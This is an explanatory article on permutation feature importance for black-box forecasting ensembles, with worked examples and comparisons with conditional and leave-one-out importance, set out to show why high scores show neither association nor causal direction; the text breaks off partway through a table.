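# Permutation variable importance for black-box forecasting ensembles, and why it cannot establish causal direction

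## How permutation importance works and what it is applied to

Permutation importance scores the inputs of a trained prediction model. An analyst shuffles one input's values at random across the cases, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The score is high if the error rises steeply and close to zero if it hardly changes. The method goes back to Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001), and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) notes that it has since become widely used.

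Permutation importance is appealing largely because it requires only predictions from the model, so the same few lines of code work on a one-line formula and on a forecaster that combines hundreds of models. The output is a ranked list of inputs. If temperature ranks first in a forecast of electricity demand, the list looks much like a ranking of the causes of demand. Whether it can be read that way depends on how the procedure works.

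### Forecasts, errors and held-out data

A forecasting model uses inputs (also called features, predictors or covariates) to predict a target, the quantity someone wants to know in advance. For example, *Prediction of airport on-time performance* (Lemay and Bastin, 2026) uses data on about 650,000 flights at a major international airport. One of its targets is how many minutes late a flight will be, and its inputs include the weather forecast, how busy the airport is, and how punctual the same flight number has been in the past. In many forecasting problems, the inputs include earlier values of the target, such as last week's sales in a forecast of next week's.

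Training a model means adjusting it until its predictions fit a set of past cases. The usual measures of fit use the gap between prediction and outcome in each case. Mean absolute error averages the size of the gaps. Mean squared error averages their squares, so one miss of 4 units raises the error as much as sixteen misses of 1 unit.

A flexible model can reach a very low error on its training cases by memorising accidents in them, so analysts measure its error on held-out cases that were not used for training. Permutation importance needs the same precaution. *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS LMU in Munich, gives an example in which the target and all twenty inputs were unrelated random numbers and the model was trained on only 50 cases. Shuffling some of the inputs in the training data raised the error, because the model had fitted coincidences there.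 In fresh data, permutation importance correctly showed that no input mattered.

With time series, the held-out cases should also come later than the training cases, since a real forecaster has no data from the future. In *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025) held out the last few windows of each series, trained on the data before them, forecast the next window, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the process.

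### Ensembles

An ensemble forecasts by combining the predictions of several models, called its members. Weather services, financial modellers and epidemiologists all use ensembles. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions from more than 90 research groups, and the combined forecast became the official short-term forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026, *modelimportance*).

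Ensembles differ in how they build their members. A random forest consists of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no splits ("is it warmer than 20 degrees?") that ends in a prediction. Breiman's method grows each tree on a random sample of the training cases and considers only a few randomly picked inputs at each split, so the trees differ from one another. To forecast a number, the forest averages their predictions. Gradient boosting also uses trees but builds them in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Its forecast is the sum of all the trees' contributions.

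Other ensembles mix models of quite different kinds. Bosch and colleagues combined eleven, among them classical statistical methods, boosted trees, neural networks and one model pretrained on a large collection of other time series. The usual way to combine such members is a weighted sum,

$$\hat{y} = w_1\hat{y}_1 + w_2\hat{y}_2 + \dots + w_M\hat{y}_M ,$$

where $\hat{y}_m$ is the prediction of member $m$ and $w_m$ its weight. The weights can all be equal, or they can follow each member's past accuracy, or an algorithm can choose them to minimise the error on held-out data. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the modern literature to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger and report that plain averages have been surprisingly hard to beat. Bosch and colleagues did beat them, on 50 data sets, with learned weights and with combinations stacked in layers.

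Combining helps most when the members' errors have opposite signs and cancel. In a toy example with four held-out days, the temperature $T$ (in arbitrary units) is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the weekend flag $W$ is 0 on the two weekdays and 1 on the two weekend days. One member predicts demand as $2T$, and the other as $2T+4W$.

| Day | $T$ | $W$ | Actual demand | Member A: $2T$ | Member B: $2T+4W$ | Average: $2T+2W$ |
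|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

Member A does not account for weekends, so its forecasts are 2 too low on both of them. Member B overestimates the weekend effect, and its forecasts are 2 too high. Each member has a mean squared error of 2, but the average of their forecasts has no error. The errors of real members seldom cancel completely. Wang and colleagues point out that members usually train on overlapping information with similar methods, so their errors tend to be correlated.

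Here anyone can add the two formulas and see how the ensemble uses each input. This soon becomes impossible with larger ensembles. Breiman called a forest of trees "impenetrable" to simple interpretation, and he used a thousand trees when he first computed importance scores. The layered ensembles of Bosch and colleagues pass eleven forecasts through up to fourteen combining rules and then combine the results again. Such a model is commonly called a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret.

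Permutation importance works for both kinds, provided the analyst can run the model on altered inputs. An organiser who has only the forecasts submitted by other teams cannot use it, because they cannot run those teams' models on shuffled data. The software of Kim and colleagues is designed for that situation, but instead of the importance of an input variable, it measures how much the ensemble's accuracy changes when a member is removed.

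### The procedure

The steps are short.

1. Train the model once. It does not change again.
2. Measure its error on held-out data.
3. Take the column of values for one input and shuffle it, leaving the other inputs and the target in place.
4. Run the same model on the altered table and measure the error again.
5. Subtract the original error from the new one.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with fresh shuffles and average the differences. Then restore the column and go on to the next input.

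As a formula, for input $j$ and $K$ shuffles,

$$\mathrm{PI}_j \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Err}\big(f, D_{j,k}\big)\;-\;\mathrm{Err}\big(f, D\big),$$

where $f$ is the trained model, $D$ the held-out data, $D_{j,k}$ the same data after the $k$-th shuffle of column $j$, and $\mathrm{Err}$ the chosen average error. Some software measures accuracy, where higher is better, and subtracts the other way round, so that a positive number still means the input helped.

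Shuffling is a good way to remove an input's information because it changes little else. The column keeps the same values, and so the same average and spread, but the values no longer line up with their original cases. Shuffling also breaks the input's relationships with the other inputs. When inputs are correlated, this can produce combinations that never occur, such as a January date with a July temperature, and misleading scores.

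Permutation importance uses the same fitted model throughout, which *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes as fitting once and evaluating twice. Leave-one-out importance instead retrains the model without the input and compares the two versions. This is slower and measures something different, because a retrained model can partly compensate for the missing input by using those that remain.

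Breiman originally designed permutation importance for random forests. Each tree's random sample leaves out about a third of the training cases, and these "out-of-bag" cases serve as that tree's held-out data. He shuffled one variable among them, ran them through the tree, combined the votes of all the trees, and reported the percentage rise in the error rate. In one example, he predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the vote on issue 4 tripled the error rate. A forest using only that vote misclassified 4.3% of the members, about the same as a forest using all 16.

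Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, defined permutation importance for any prediction model. They shuffle an input to the model as a whole, whereas random forest software in Breiman's tradition works tree by tree. Their measure, "model reliance", compares the expected error when an input is switched between independent cases with the ordinary expected error. They mainly use the ratio of the two, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the error, but they note that the difference would also work.

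Scores are in the units of the error measure, so a number means little without them. In the Munich slides, shuffling the year raises the mean absolute error of a bicycle rental model by 816 rentals. The choice of measure can also change which inputs appear important. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, describes a model of diabetes progression with 30 shuffles per input. A blood measurement, body mass index, blood pressure and sex all score clearly above zero under two of its three measures, but sex no longer does under the third, percentage error.

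### The four days again

Before any shuffling, the ensemble $2T+2W$ has zero error on the four days. Suppose we shuffle the temperatures into the order 3, 1, 4, 2, then restore them and shuffle the weekend flags into the order 1, 0, 0, 1.

| Day | Actual demand | Prediction, $T$ shuffled | Squared error | Prediction, $W$ shuffled | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
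| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Mean | | | **10** | | **2** |

Temperature therefore scores 10 and the weekend flag scores 2. The formula multiplies both inputs by 2, so the gap comes entirely from temperature varying more over the four days than the flag, which is always 0 or 1.

The scores from these two shuffles, 10 and 2, equal the averages over all 24 possible orderings of the four values. A single shuffle can give a very different score. Reversing the temperatures gives 20, and swapping only the first two gives 2. One in six shuffles of the weekend flags leaves the column unchanged, which gives a score of 0. Step 6 therefore repeats the shuffle, which matters most when there are few cases.

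Software packages can give slightly different scores even with unlimited repeats. A random shuffle sometimes pairs a case with itself, but Fisher and colleagues leave out those pairings and average over all pairs of different cases. In the four-day example, this raises the scores to about 13.3 and 2.7, but the difference is negligible with thousands of cases. Their ratio version of the score, which divides by the original error, is undefined here because that error is zero.

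### Reliance, sign and cause

A score of 10 for temperature means that this particular model, on these days, would lose 10 units of accuracy if its temperature readings were scrambled. Another equally accurate model can have different scores. A decision tree that used only temperature could also get all four days right, by returning 2, 4, 8 and 10 for temperatures of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its temperature score would average 20, and its weekend score would be 0 even though the first model does rely on the weekend input. Fisher and colleagues built their paper around the problem that many models can predict about equally well while relying on different inputs. Scores from a poor model can also mislead, because an input with a low score in a bad model may be very important in a good one, as the scikit-learn documentation warns.

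Permutation importance does not show whether the forecast rises or falls as the input increases. Suppose the target is heating fuel, which people use less of on warm days, and the exact formula is $10-2T+2W$. Actual demand is 8, 6, 6 and 4. Reordering the temperatures to 3, 1, 4, 2 changes the predictions to 4, 8, 4 and 8, for a mean squared error of 10. The score is the same as before, even though the relationship with temperature is reversed. An analyst needs another tool to find the sign, such as a plot of the average prediction against the input. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) distinguish methods for a feature's "effect", meaning the direction and size of the change in the prediction, from methods for its importance.

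The word "direction" has two meanings here. When Lemay and Bastin write that permutation importance gives no information about direction, they mean the sign, up or down. Causal direction concerns which of two variables would change if someone changed the other from outside. A plot of how the prediction responds to an input can show the sign of that response, but it can't establish causal direction, because a prediction can respond to things that have no influence on the outcome.

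A **causal graph** is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Rain makes the road wet and a wet road lengthens braking distances, so the graph is rain → wet road → braking distance. A **common cause**, or confounder, is a third variable that affects two others and makes them correlated. Hot days increase both ice cream sales and sunburn, so each helps predict the other, although neither causes the other. An **intervention** sets a variable from outside instead of just observing it. For example, pushing a barometer's needle down by hand is an intervention, and it doesn't cause a storm, even though a falling barometer is good evidence that one is coming.

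A forecasting model trained on ordinary observations uses barometer readings because they help predict the weather. Shuffling the readings would make its forecasts worse, so the barometer would get a high importance score. The shuffle changes only the model's input data and leaves the recorded weather the same, so it is not an intervention, even though the analyst changes the values by hand.

Molnar and colleagues conclude that an input with a positive permutation score may be a cause of the target, an effect of it, or neither. They illustrate this with simulated data from a known causal graph. A linear model used all five inputs, each with a coefficient of about a third in magnitude, and accounted for 94% of the variation in the target, but three of the inputs were not causes of it. In Breiman's earlier congressional example, from 2001, the vote on issue 4 was by far the most important input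 for predicting party. One vote does not determine a member's party, however, and it is much more natural to suppose that party shaped the vote.

Molnar and colleagues add that even a model that used only true causes would not be a safe guide to action, because intervening on one input can also change others. For example, if an airport moved a flight to a quieter hour, the flight's gate and the runway traffic would probably change too.

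Lemay and Bastin built separate models to predict delays and to explain them. They reasoned that a flight number's past punctuality is associated with delay but does not cause it, so they included it in the predictive models and left it out of the explanatory ones. They made this decision when they chose the inputs, based on their own understanding of how airports work.

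## What a high or low score says about association

Association is a weaker claim than causation, since it means only that knowing one variable helps to predict another. An input with a high permutation score is usually associated with the target, but not always. An input can also score zero despite being associated with the target. Both exceptions can occur in models that predict well.

### The linear case

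Linear models are the easiest place to start, because the expected score has a short formula. Suppose the model predicts

$$f(x) = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_px_p ,$$

and let $e$ be its error on a case, the outcome minus the prediction. Shuffling input $j$ replaces its value $x_j$ with a value $x_j'$ from a random case, so the error becomes $e + b_j(x_j - x_j')$. Squaring this, averaging, and subtracting the original mean squared error gives

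$$\mathrm{PI}_j = 2\,b_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j) + 2\,b_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(e, x_j).$$

The first term has a factor of 2 because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw. The second term is zero if the model's errors are uncorrelated with the input, as they are when the coefficients are correct. The expected score is then twice the squared coefficient times the input's variance. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) derive this result in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, though they report its square root.

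In the four-day example, the ensemble $2T+2W$ fits perfectly, so the short formula applies. The variance is 1.25 for the temperatures 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 0.25 for the weekend flags. The formula gives $2 \times 4 \times 1.25 = 10$ for temperature and $2 \times 4 \times 0.25 = 2$ for the flag, which match the averages over all 24 orderings. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ in the variance gives 13.3 and 2.7, which are the scores under Fisher and colleagues' definition.

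The same reasoning applies to curved relationships, as long as the model adds up a separate contribution from each input. *A Central Limit Theorem for the Permutation Importance Measure* (Föge, Schmid and colleagues, 2024) shows that if such a model is exactly right, an input's score is twice the variance of its contribution. The temperature-only decision tree's outputs, 2, 4, 8 and 10, have a variance of 10, so temperature's score is 20.

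Switching temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change its score, because the coefficient shrinks as the variance grows. The score does depend on the range of conditions in the test data. If an analyst tests a demand model only on a month of steady weather, temperature will score low even if its coefficient is large.

The short formula does not include the correlation between the inputs. Temperature and the weekend flag have a correlation of 0.89 over the four days, but their scores would be the same if they were uncorrelated. Bladen and colleagues prove this for linear models and find it a reasonable approximation for random forests, although forests tend to split on correlated inputs more often.

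The covariance term matters when the coefficients are wrong. Suppose the model has a small coefficient on an input that is unrelated to the target and to every other input. The first term is positive, but the errors now contain $-b_jx_j$, so the second term cancels it exactly and the expected score on held-out data is zero, as it should be. This cancellation can fail when the irrelevant input is correlated with other inputs.

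### Association alone and given the other inputs

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) separates two meanings of association. An input is associated with the target **on its own** if knowing it improves a prediction made with no other information. It is associated **given the other inputs** if knowing it improves a prediction that already uses all of them. The first means that the input $X_j$ and the target $Y$ are dependent, and the second means that they are dependent conditional on $X_{-j}$, all the inputs except $X_j$.

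A doctor might want to know which blood markers are associated with a disease, each considered on its own. The doctor might also want to know whether a marker is worth measuring when the lab already measures ten others, which depends on the marker's association with the disease given those ten.

Neither kind of association implies the other. Over the four days, the weekend flag is associated with demand, which averages 9 at the weekend and 3 on weekdays. But each temperature occurs on only one day, so temperature determines whether it is the weekend, and the flag adds no information about demand once the temperature is known.

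Conversely, a variable can be associated with the target given another variable, but not on its own. An example is "exclusive or", where the target is 1 if two fair coins land differently and 0 if they match. Knowing one coin leaves the target equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the two coins together determine it.

Ewald and colleagues point out that no single importance score can reveal both kinds of association. They treat permutation importance as a measure of association on its own, then show how it can be inaccurate even for that purpose.

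### High scores without association, and zero scores with it

In their simplest counterexample, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical, have a variance of 1, and are unrelated to the target, which also has a variance of 1. The model predicts $x_1 - x_2$, which is always zero. This is the best possible prediction, and its mean squared error is 1. Shuffling $x_1$ breaks the match between the two inputs, so the model predicts the difference between two unrelated numbers and the error rises to 3. $x_1$ therefore scores 2, as the linear formula gives for a coefficient of 1, even though it is useless for predicting the target.

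Training can produce a model that gives high scores to irrelevant inputs. Ewald and colleagues simulated a target that depended on two inputs, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and added an irrelevant input $x_1$ with an almost exact copy, $x_2$. A linear model with interaction terms, trained on 7,000 cases, accounted for 99.7% of the variation in fresh data. It also contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. This term is nearly zero in real data, so it barely affected the model's accuracy, but shuffling either input made it large. By the formula, the term alone contributes about $2 \times 0.36^2 = 0.26$ to each input's score, about 25 times the model's mean squared error of 0.0103. This happens because shuffling creates impossible combinations of inputs, and the model has to extrapolate to them. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examines this problem.

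Importance scores can mislead even when inputs are uncorrelated. In the exclusive-or example, the coins are independent and the model is perfect. Shuffling one coin turns the model's predictions into guesses, and the share of wrong answers rises from zero to a half. Both coins therefore score high, although neither is associated with the target on its own. Each score reflects what one coin adds to the other, so a high score does not show that a coin can predict the target alone.

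An input can also score zero and still be associated with the target. For example, demand may be much less predictable on public holidays but no higher or lower on average. A model trained to minimise squared error should predict the average and ignore the holiday input, which then scores exactly zero even though it would be essential for forecasting a range. An input can also score zero because the model did not learn a relationship or used a substitute. In the simulation, $x_4$ was a noisy copy of another input, $x_3$. The model relied on $x_4$, and permutation importance did not detect $x_3$ even though it was strongly associated with the target.

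According to Ewald and colleagues, a non-zero score implies that an input on its own is associated with the target if, among cases with the same target value, that input is independent of the other inputs. Identical inputs fail this condition. So do the two coins, because when the target is 1, one coin must be heads and the other tails. Several thermometers with independent errors would satisfy it if the target were the true temperature of the room. The inputs to demand forecasts usually will not. If warm days and weekends both raise demand, then of two days with equal demand, the one at the weekend will tend to be cooler. Ewald and colleagues call the independence assumptions "typically unrealistic".

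The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the additive models that Föge and colleagues study, with independent inputs and a correct model, a non-zero score means that the input's contribution varies, so the average of the target varies with the input. Without any conditions, a non-zero expected score guarantees only that the input is related to the target, the other inputs, or some combination of them. If the input were independent of all of these taken together, shuffling it would not change the data's statistical properties, so the expected error could not change.

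Inferring no association from a zero score requires more assumptions. The input must be independent of the other inputs, both overall and among cases with the same target value. The model must also output the best possible probabilities, and the error measure must be cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, so it rewards getting the whole distribution right, not just the average.

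### Conditional and leave-one-out importance

Conditional importance and leave-one-out importance both concern association given the other inputs. **Conditional importance** keeps the model fixed, like permutation importance, but replaces each value of the input with one that is plausible given the case's other inputs. The replacement comes from the distribution $P(X_j \mid X_{-j})$ instead of the overall distribution $P(X_j)$. **Leave-one-out importance**, the rise in error after retraining without the input, is

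$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathrm{Err}(f_{-j}) - \mathrm{Err}(f),$$

where $f_{-j}$ is the retrained model.

Conditional importance correctly handles the counterexamples with high scores. When the inputs are identical, the only plausible value of $x_1$ is the one it already has, so the score is zero. In the coin example, one coin does not restrict the other's replacement value, so the score stays high. This is correct because each coin adds information once the other is known. Ewald and colleagues prove that, for any model, a non-zero conditional score implies that the input is associated with the target given the other inputs. Leave-one-out importance supports the same conclusion only if the models with and without the input are both the best possible. Under squared error, both measures fail on the example of the input that controls only the spread.

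For the four days, treated as if they were all the data there could be, the three measures give quite different numbers.

| Measure | Temperature | Weekend flag |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 10 | 2 |
| Conditional importance | 2 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out importance | 1 | 0 |

The conditional score for temperature comes from swapping temperatures only between the two weekdays and between the two weekend days. Each swap moves the prediction by 2 on both days, and half the random draws make no swap, so the squared error averages 2. Without temperature, the best retrained model predicts 3 on weekdays and 9 at weekends, and is off by 1 every day. The flag scores zero on both measures because it can be worked out from the temperature.

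The conditional score for temperature is exactly twice the leave-one-out score. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026) prove in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* that this holds in general for squared error and the best possible models. Replacing a value with a random plausible one increases the error by the variance of the original plus the variance of the replacement. A retrained model in effect uses the average of the plausible values, so its error increases only by the variance of the original. Their result corrects a theorem in the 2021 journal version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, which states that the two measures are equal.

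In a linear model, permutation importance is $2b_j^2$ times the input's full variance. Conditional importance is $2b_j^2$ times the variance that remains once the other inputs are known, and leave-one-out importance is half of that. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, a variance of 1 and coefficients of 1, each has a permutation score of 2, a conditional score of 0.38 and a leave-one-out score of 0.19. If the inputs are independent, permutation and conditional importance are equal. Specialists in sensitivity analysis call leave-one-out importance the total Sobol index. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* derives how permutation scores relate to such indices with and without limits on the shuffle.

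Ewald and colleagues show on real data that permutation and leave-one-out importance can rank inputs differently. They trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 inputs over 731 days, and it accounted for 90% of the variation in test data. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 were among the top six inputs on both measures, but in a different order. The other two were year and month under permutation importance, and wind speed and the general weather situation under leave-one-out importance.

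The calendar inputs probably explain much of this. The number of days since the start of 2011 determines both the year and the month. A forest that splits on the year will make large errors when the year's values are scrambled, but a forest trained without the year can recover it from the day count. No other input can replace wind speed in this way. Permutation scores are therefore useful for learning what this forest relies on, while leave-one-out scores help an analyst decide which measurements to stop collecting.

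Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault that permutation importance is insensitive to such overlaps. Dorador (2025) argues in *One Permutation Is All You Need* that the criticism is undeserved. When measuring how much a particular fitted model relies on an input, it doesn't matter whether another model could predict as well without it. This is a fair defence for audits of a model, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to learn about the data, because the model $x_1 - x_2$ relies on $x_1$ even though the target is unrelated to $x_1$.

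Conditional scores can also mislead. *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses both temperature and season. Each is largely predictable from the other, so both can score low even if together they matter a great deal. Replacing the two as a group addresses this. For testing association alone, Ewald and colleagues suggest that a direct test of dependence between the input and the target may be simpler than any importance score.

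### Uncertainty in the scores

All these results concern expected scores. An actual score also depends on the random shuffles, which cases are in the test data, and how training turned out.

**Shuffling** is the easiest source of error to control. In *FORTE*, Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Pinterest that looks for removable inputs in recommendation models. They note that the score from a single shuffle is an unbiased estimate of the average over all shuffles, and that averaging $R$ shuffles divides the variance by $R$. But a larger test set also reduces the variance of each shuffle's score, so they prefer to use computing time on more cases. For a linear model that fits perfectly, the standard deviation of a one-shuffle score is its average divided by $\sqrt{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of test cases. That is 58% of the average with four cases and 1% with 10,000.

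Dorador removes the randomness by sorting the input's values and shifting each one halfway round the list. This gives the same score every time, but that score can differ from the average over random shuffles. In the four-day example, the shift puts the temperatures in the order 3, 4, 1, 2 and the flags in the order 1, 1, 0, 0. The scores are then 16 and 4, while the averages are 10 and 2. Dorador rescales scores to sum to one, which makes the difference smaller, with shares of 80% and 20% instead of 83% and 17%.

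Dorador tested the method in 192 simulated settings. In the 48 that used linear regression, its scores had an average correlation of 0.953 with the true importances, compared with 0.910 for ten random shuffles, and it took about a quarter of the time. Reduced randomness in the shuffling is probably not the main reason for the better accuracy, because going from one random shuffle to ten raised the correlation only from 0.900 to 0.910. Dorador's method also measures how far the predictions move instead of how much the error grows, so it avoids the noise in the outcomes. This makes its scores less suited to questions of association, because if a model happens to give a pure-noise input a nonzero coefficient, that input gets a positive score even though the expected rise in error is zero.

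Finite test data adds a second source of error. The score is the average rise in error across cases, so an analyst can compute its standard error or test whether it is above zero. *AICO* (2025) instead tests whether masking the input makes predictions worse in most held-out cases. Föge and colleagues proved the first central limit theorem for random forest permutation importance. Under this theorem, the score's distribution approaches a bell curve as the data grow, which supports the usual confidence intervals. Their proof requires independent inputs, additive effects and bounded noise, and it covers only inputs that contribute something.

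That last requirement is a problem because a test is usually meant to find out whether the input contributes anything. Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain why for conditional importance. If an input adds nothing, a good model barely uses it, and the case-by-case differences shrink towards zero along with their average. The ratio of the average to its standard error then need not follow a bell curve, so a standard t-test is invalid. One fix is to widen the interval artificially. On a breast cancer data set, the wider interval was so cautious that it identified no important inputs. A Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, identified some while controlling false alarms.

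They also prove that conditional importance gives an irrelevant input a score of zero if either the prediction model or the model of plausible replacement values is accurate. Leave-one-out importance needs both of its models to be accurate.

A larger test set can make ordinary permutation importance more misleading. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that, in the linear case, the score of an irrelevant input that is correlated with others does not shrink to zero as the test set grows. The fitted coefficients are slightly off, and terms that would cancel for an independent input do not cancel. More test data make the estimate of this nonzero score more precise, so the input will eventually test as significant.

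Retraining can change the ranking even when the data stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with SHAP, a different importance method that divides each prediction among the inputs. Across 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds, 23% of pairs of inputs had an unstable order. The figure was 37% when the data were split into new training and test sets each time. The paper attributes about 63% of the instability to randomness in training and the rest to the changing test data. The share due to training may be higher, because a new split also changes the training data.

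The R package of Burk and colleagues distinguishes an input's importance to one fitted model from its importance to a learning method. Measuring the second requires training the method repeatedly on different samples. Because those samples overlap, the scores are not independent, and a confidence interval that ignores this would be too narrow. The package includes a t-test that corrects for the overlap, and it warns users who train on fewer than 10 samples. Burk and colleagues also recommend adjusting for the number of inputs tested, because at the usual 5% level, testing a hundred irrelevant inputs would produce about five false discoveries.

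Most of these tests need held-out data, which is a drawback when data are scarce. In *Semi-knockoffs*, Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) avoid holding out data by comparing two replacements for each value of an input. They predict the first from the remaining inputs and the second from the remaining inputs and the target, then add random residuals to both. If the input is not associated with the target given the remaining inputs, knowing the target does not help predict the input, so neither replacement should lead to systematically better predictions of the target. The test's guarantee is exact if the two rules for predicting the replacements are known, but in practice an analyst has to estimate them.

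These tests and intervals assume independent cases. Successive hours of electricity demand are not independent, so a year of hourly data contains far less information than 8,760 independent cases would, and an interval calculated as if the hours were independent will usually be too narrow.

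## Scoring an ensemble as a whole or member by member

To score an ensemble as a whole, an analyst shuffles an input, runs every member on the altered data, combines their predictions as usual, and measures how much the error of the combined forecast rises. To score it member by member, the analyst scores each member separately and averages the scores. The two methods can give very different numbers, and random forest packages do not all use the same one.

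### Where the difference comes from

Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal the target, which has a variance of 1. One member uses $x_1$ as its forecast and the other uses $x_2$. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the first member's mean squared error from 0 to 2 and leaves the second member's at 0, so the average member score for $x_1$ is 1.

The ensemble predicts $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Half of its forecast comes from the shuffled column, so its errors are half the size of the first member's. Its squared errors are therefore a quarter as large, which gives a score of 0.5.

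For squared error, the gap between the two methods has an exact formula. If the weights $w_m$ add up to one and $\bar f$ is the combined forecast, then on every case

$$(y-\bar f)^2=\sum_m w_m\,(y-f_m)^2-\sum_m w_m\,(f_m-\bar f)^2 .$$

The last sum measures how much the members disagree. Comparing the formula before and after the shuffle gives

$$\text{ensemble score} = \text{average member score} - \text{rise in disagreement}.$$

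In the example, the members agree perfectly at first. After the shuffle, their average disagreement is 0.5, and $1-0.5=0.5$.

The ensemble can also score higher than its members. With the same inputs, suppose one member predicts $x_1+x_2$, which is twice the target, while the other always predicts zero. Their average is still perfect. Shuffling $x_1$ leaves both members' mean squared error at 1, so both score zero. The ensemble still scores 0.5, because the shuffle brings the members' predictions closer together and their errors no longer cancel.

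In the four-day example of electricity demand, the two methods happen to agree.

| Input | Member A: $2T$ | Member B: $2T+4W$ | Average member score | Ensemble score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 14 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Weekend flag | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The members' forecasts differ by $4W$, and shuffling never changes how many days have $W=1$, so their average disagreement stays the same. But member A does not use the flag, and it relies more on temperature because warm days in this example fall at the weekend. Neither the average nor the ensemble score shows this difference in how the members use the inputs.

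### Three versions for random forests

Permutation importance for random forests is often called "mean decrease accuracy" (MDA). In *MDA for random forests*, Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) examined the code of four popular packages, each with roughly half a million users in 2020, and found three versions of MDA.

| Version | What it shuffles | Which error it uses | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
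| Train/test | The input's column in a separate test set, once for all trees | The whole forest's | scikit-learn, randomForestSRC |
| Breiman–Cutler | Each tree's out-of-bag cases, separately for each tree | Each tree's, then averaged | randomForest, ranger, randomForestSRC |
| Ishwaran–Kogalur | Each tree's out-of-bag cases, separately for each tree | The whole forest's, using for each case only the trees that did not train on it | randomForestSRC |

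Breiman–Cutler scores each tree separately, while the other two versions score the forest as a whole. But Ishwaran–Kogalur gives each tree its own shuffle, which can change the score substantially. Suppose half the trees in a big forest predict $x_1$ and half predict $x_2$, with both inputs again equal to the target and averaging zero. Under the train/test version, all the $x_1$ trees receive the same wrong value for a case, and the score is 0.5 as before. Under Ishwaran–Kogalur, they receive many different wrong values, which average out to about zero. The forest then predicts half the target, and the score is 0.25. Breiman–Cutler gives the same forest a score of 1.

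The randomForestSRC package also allows settings in between. It can divide the trees into blocks, compute an Ishwaran–Kogalur score for each block and average the scores. With one tree per block, this gives the Breiman–Cutler score.

The randomForest package also divides the Breiman–Cutler score by its standard deviation across trees. Bénard and colleagues consider this questionable, because the standard deviation is close to zero for an input with no influence, which can make the ratio large.

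### What the versions converge to

Bénard and colleagues worked out what each score approaches as the data grow. Let $m(X)$ be the true average of the target given the inputs, and let $X_{\pi_j}$ be the inputs after a shuffle of input $j$. The train/test and Breiman–Cutler scores both converge to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\{m(X)-m(X_{\pi_j})\}^2\big],$$

and the Ishwaran–Kogalur score converges to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\{m(X)-\mathbb{E}[m(X_{\pi_j})\mid X_{-j}]\}^2\big].$$

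The inner average in the second formula comes from the separate shuffles. With enough trees, the forest averages its predictions over all the values the shuffled input could take.

The train/test and Breiman–Cutler scores have the same limit under the theorem, although they were 0.5 and 1 in the example. The theorem assumes that each tree on its own converges to $m$, so in the limit all trees make the same predictions. It also assumes that the data cover every combination of input values, so the predictions match on shuffled cases too. Identical inputs break this second assumption. The data then never include cases where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, so the trees' predictions for such cases can keep differing however much data there is. In practice, strongly correlated inputs leave large gaps in the data, and the two scores may then differ widely.

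The train/test and Breiman–Cutler limit is the sum of three terms, none of which can be negative.

- The **unique term** is how much the correct prediction varies with the input when the other inputs stay fixed. It equals leave-one-out importance for the best possible models.
- The **shuffled term** is how much the prediction varies when the input takes shuffled values and the other inputs stay fixed. It ignores any overlap between inputs, so it can be large even if the others could replace this one.
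- The **shift term** is how far shuffling moves the average prediction for cases with the same other inputs, squared. Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for it as a measure of importance.

The Ishwaran–Kogalur limit contains only the unique and shift terms. The split also works for the four-day ensemble, which predicts perfectly.

| | Temperature | Weekend flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unique term | 1 | 0 |
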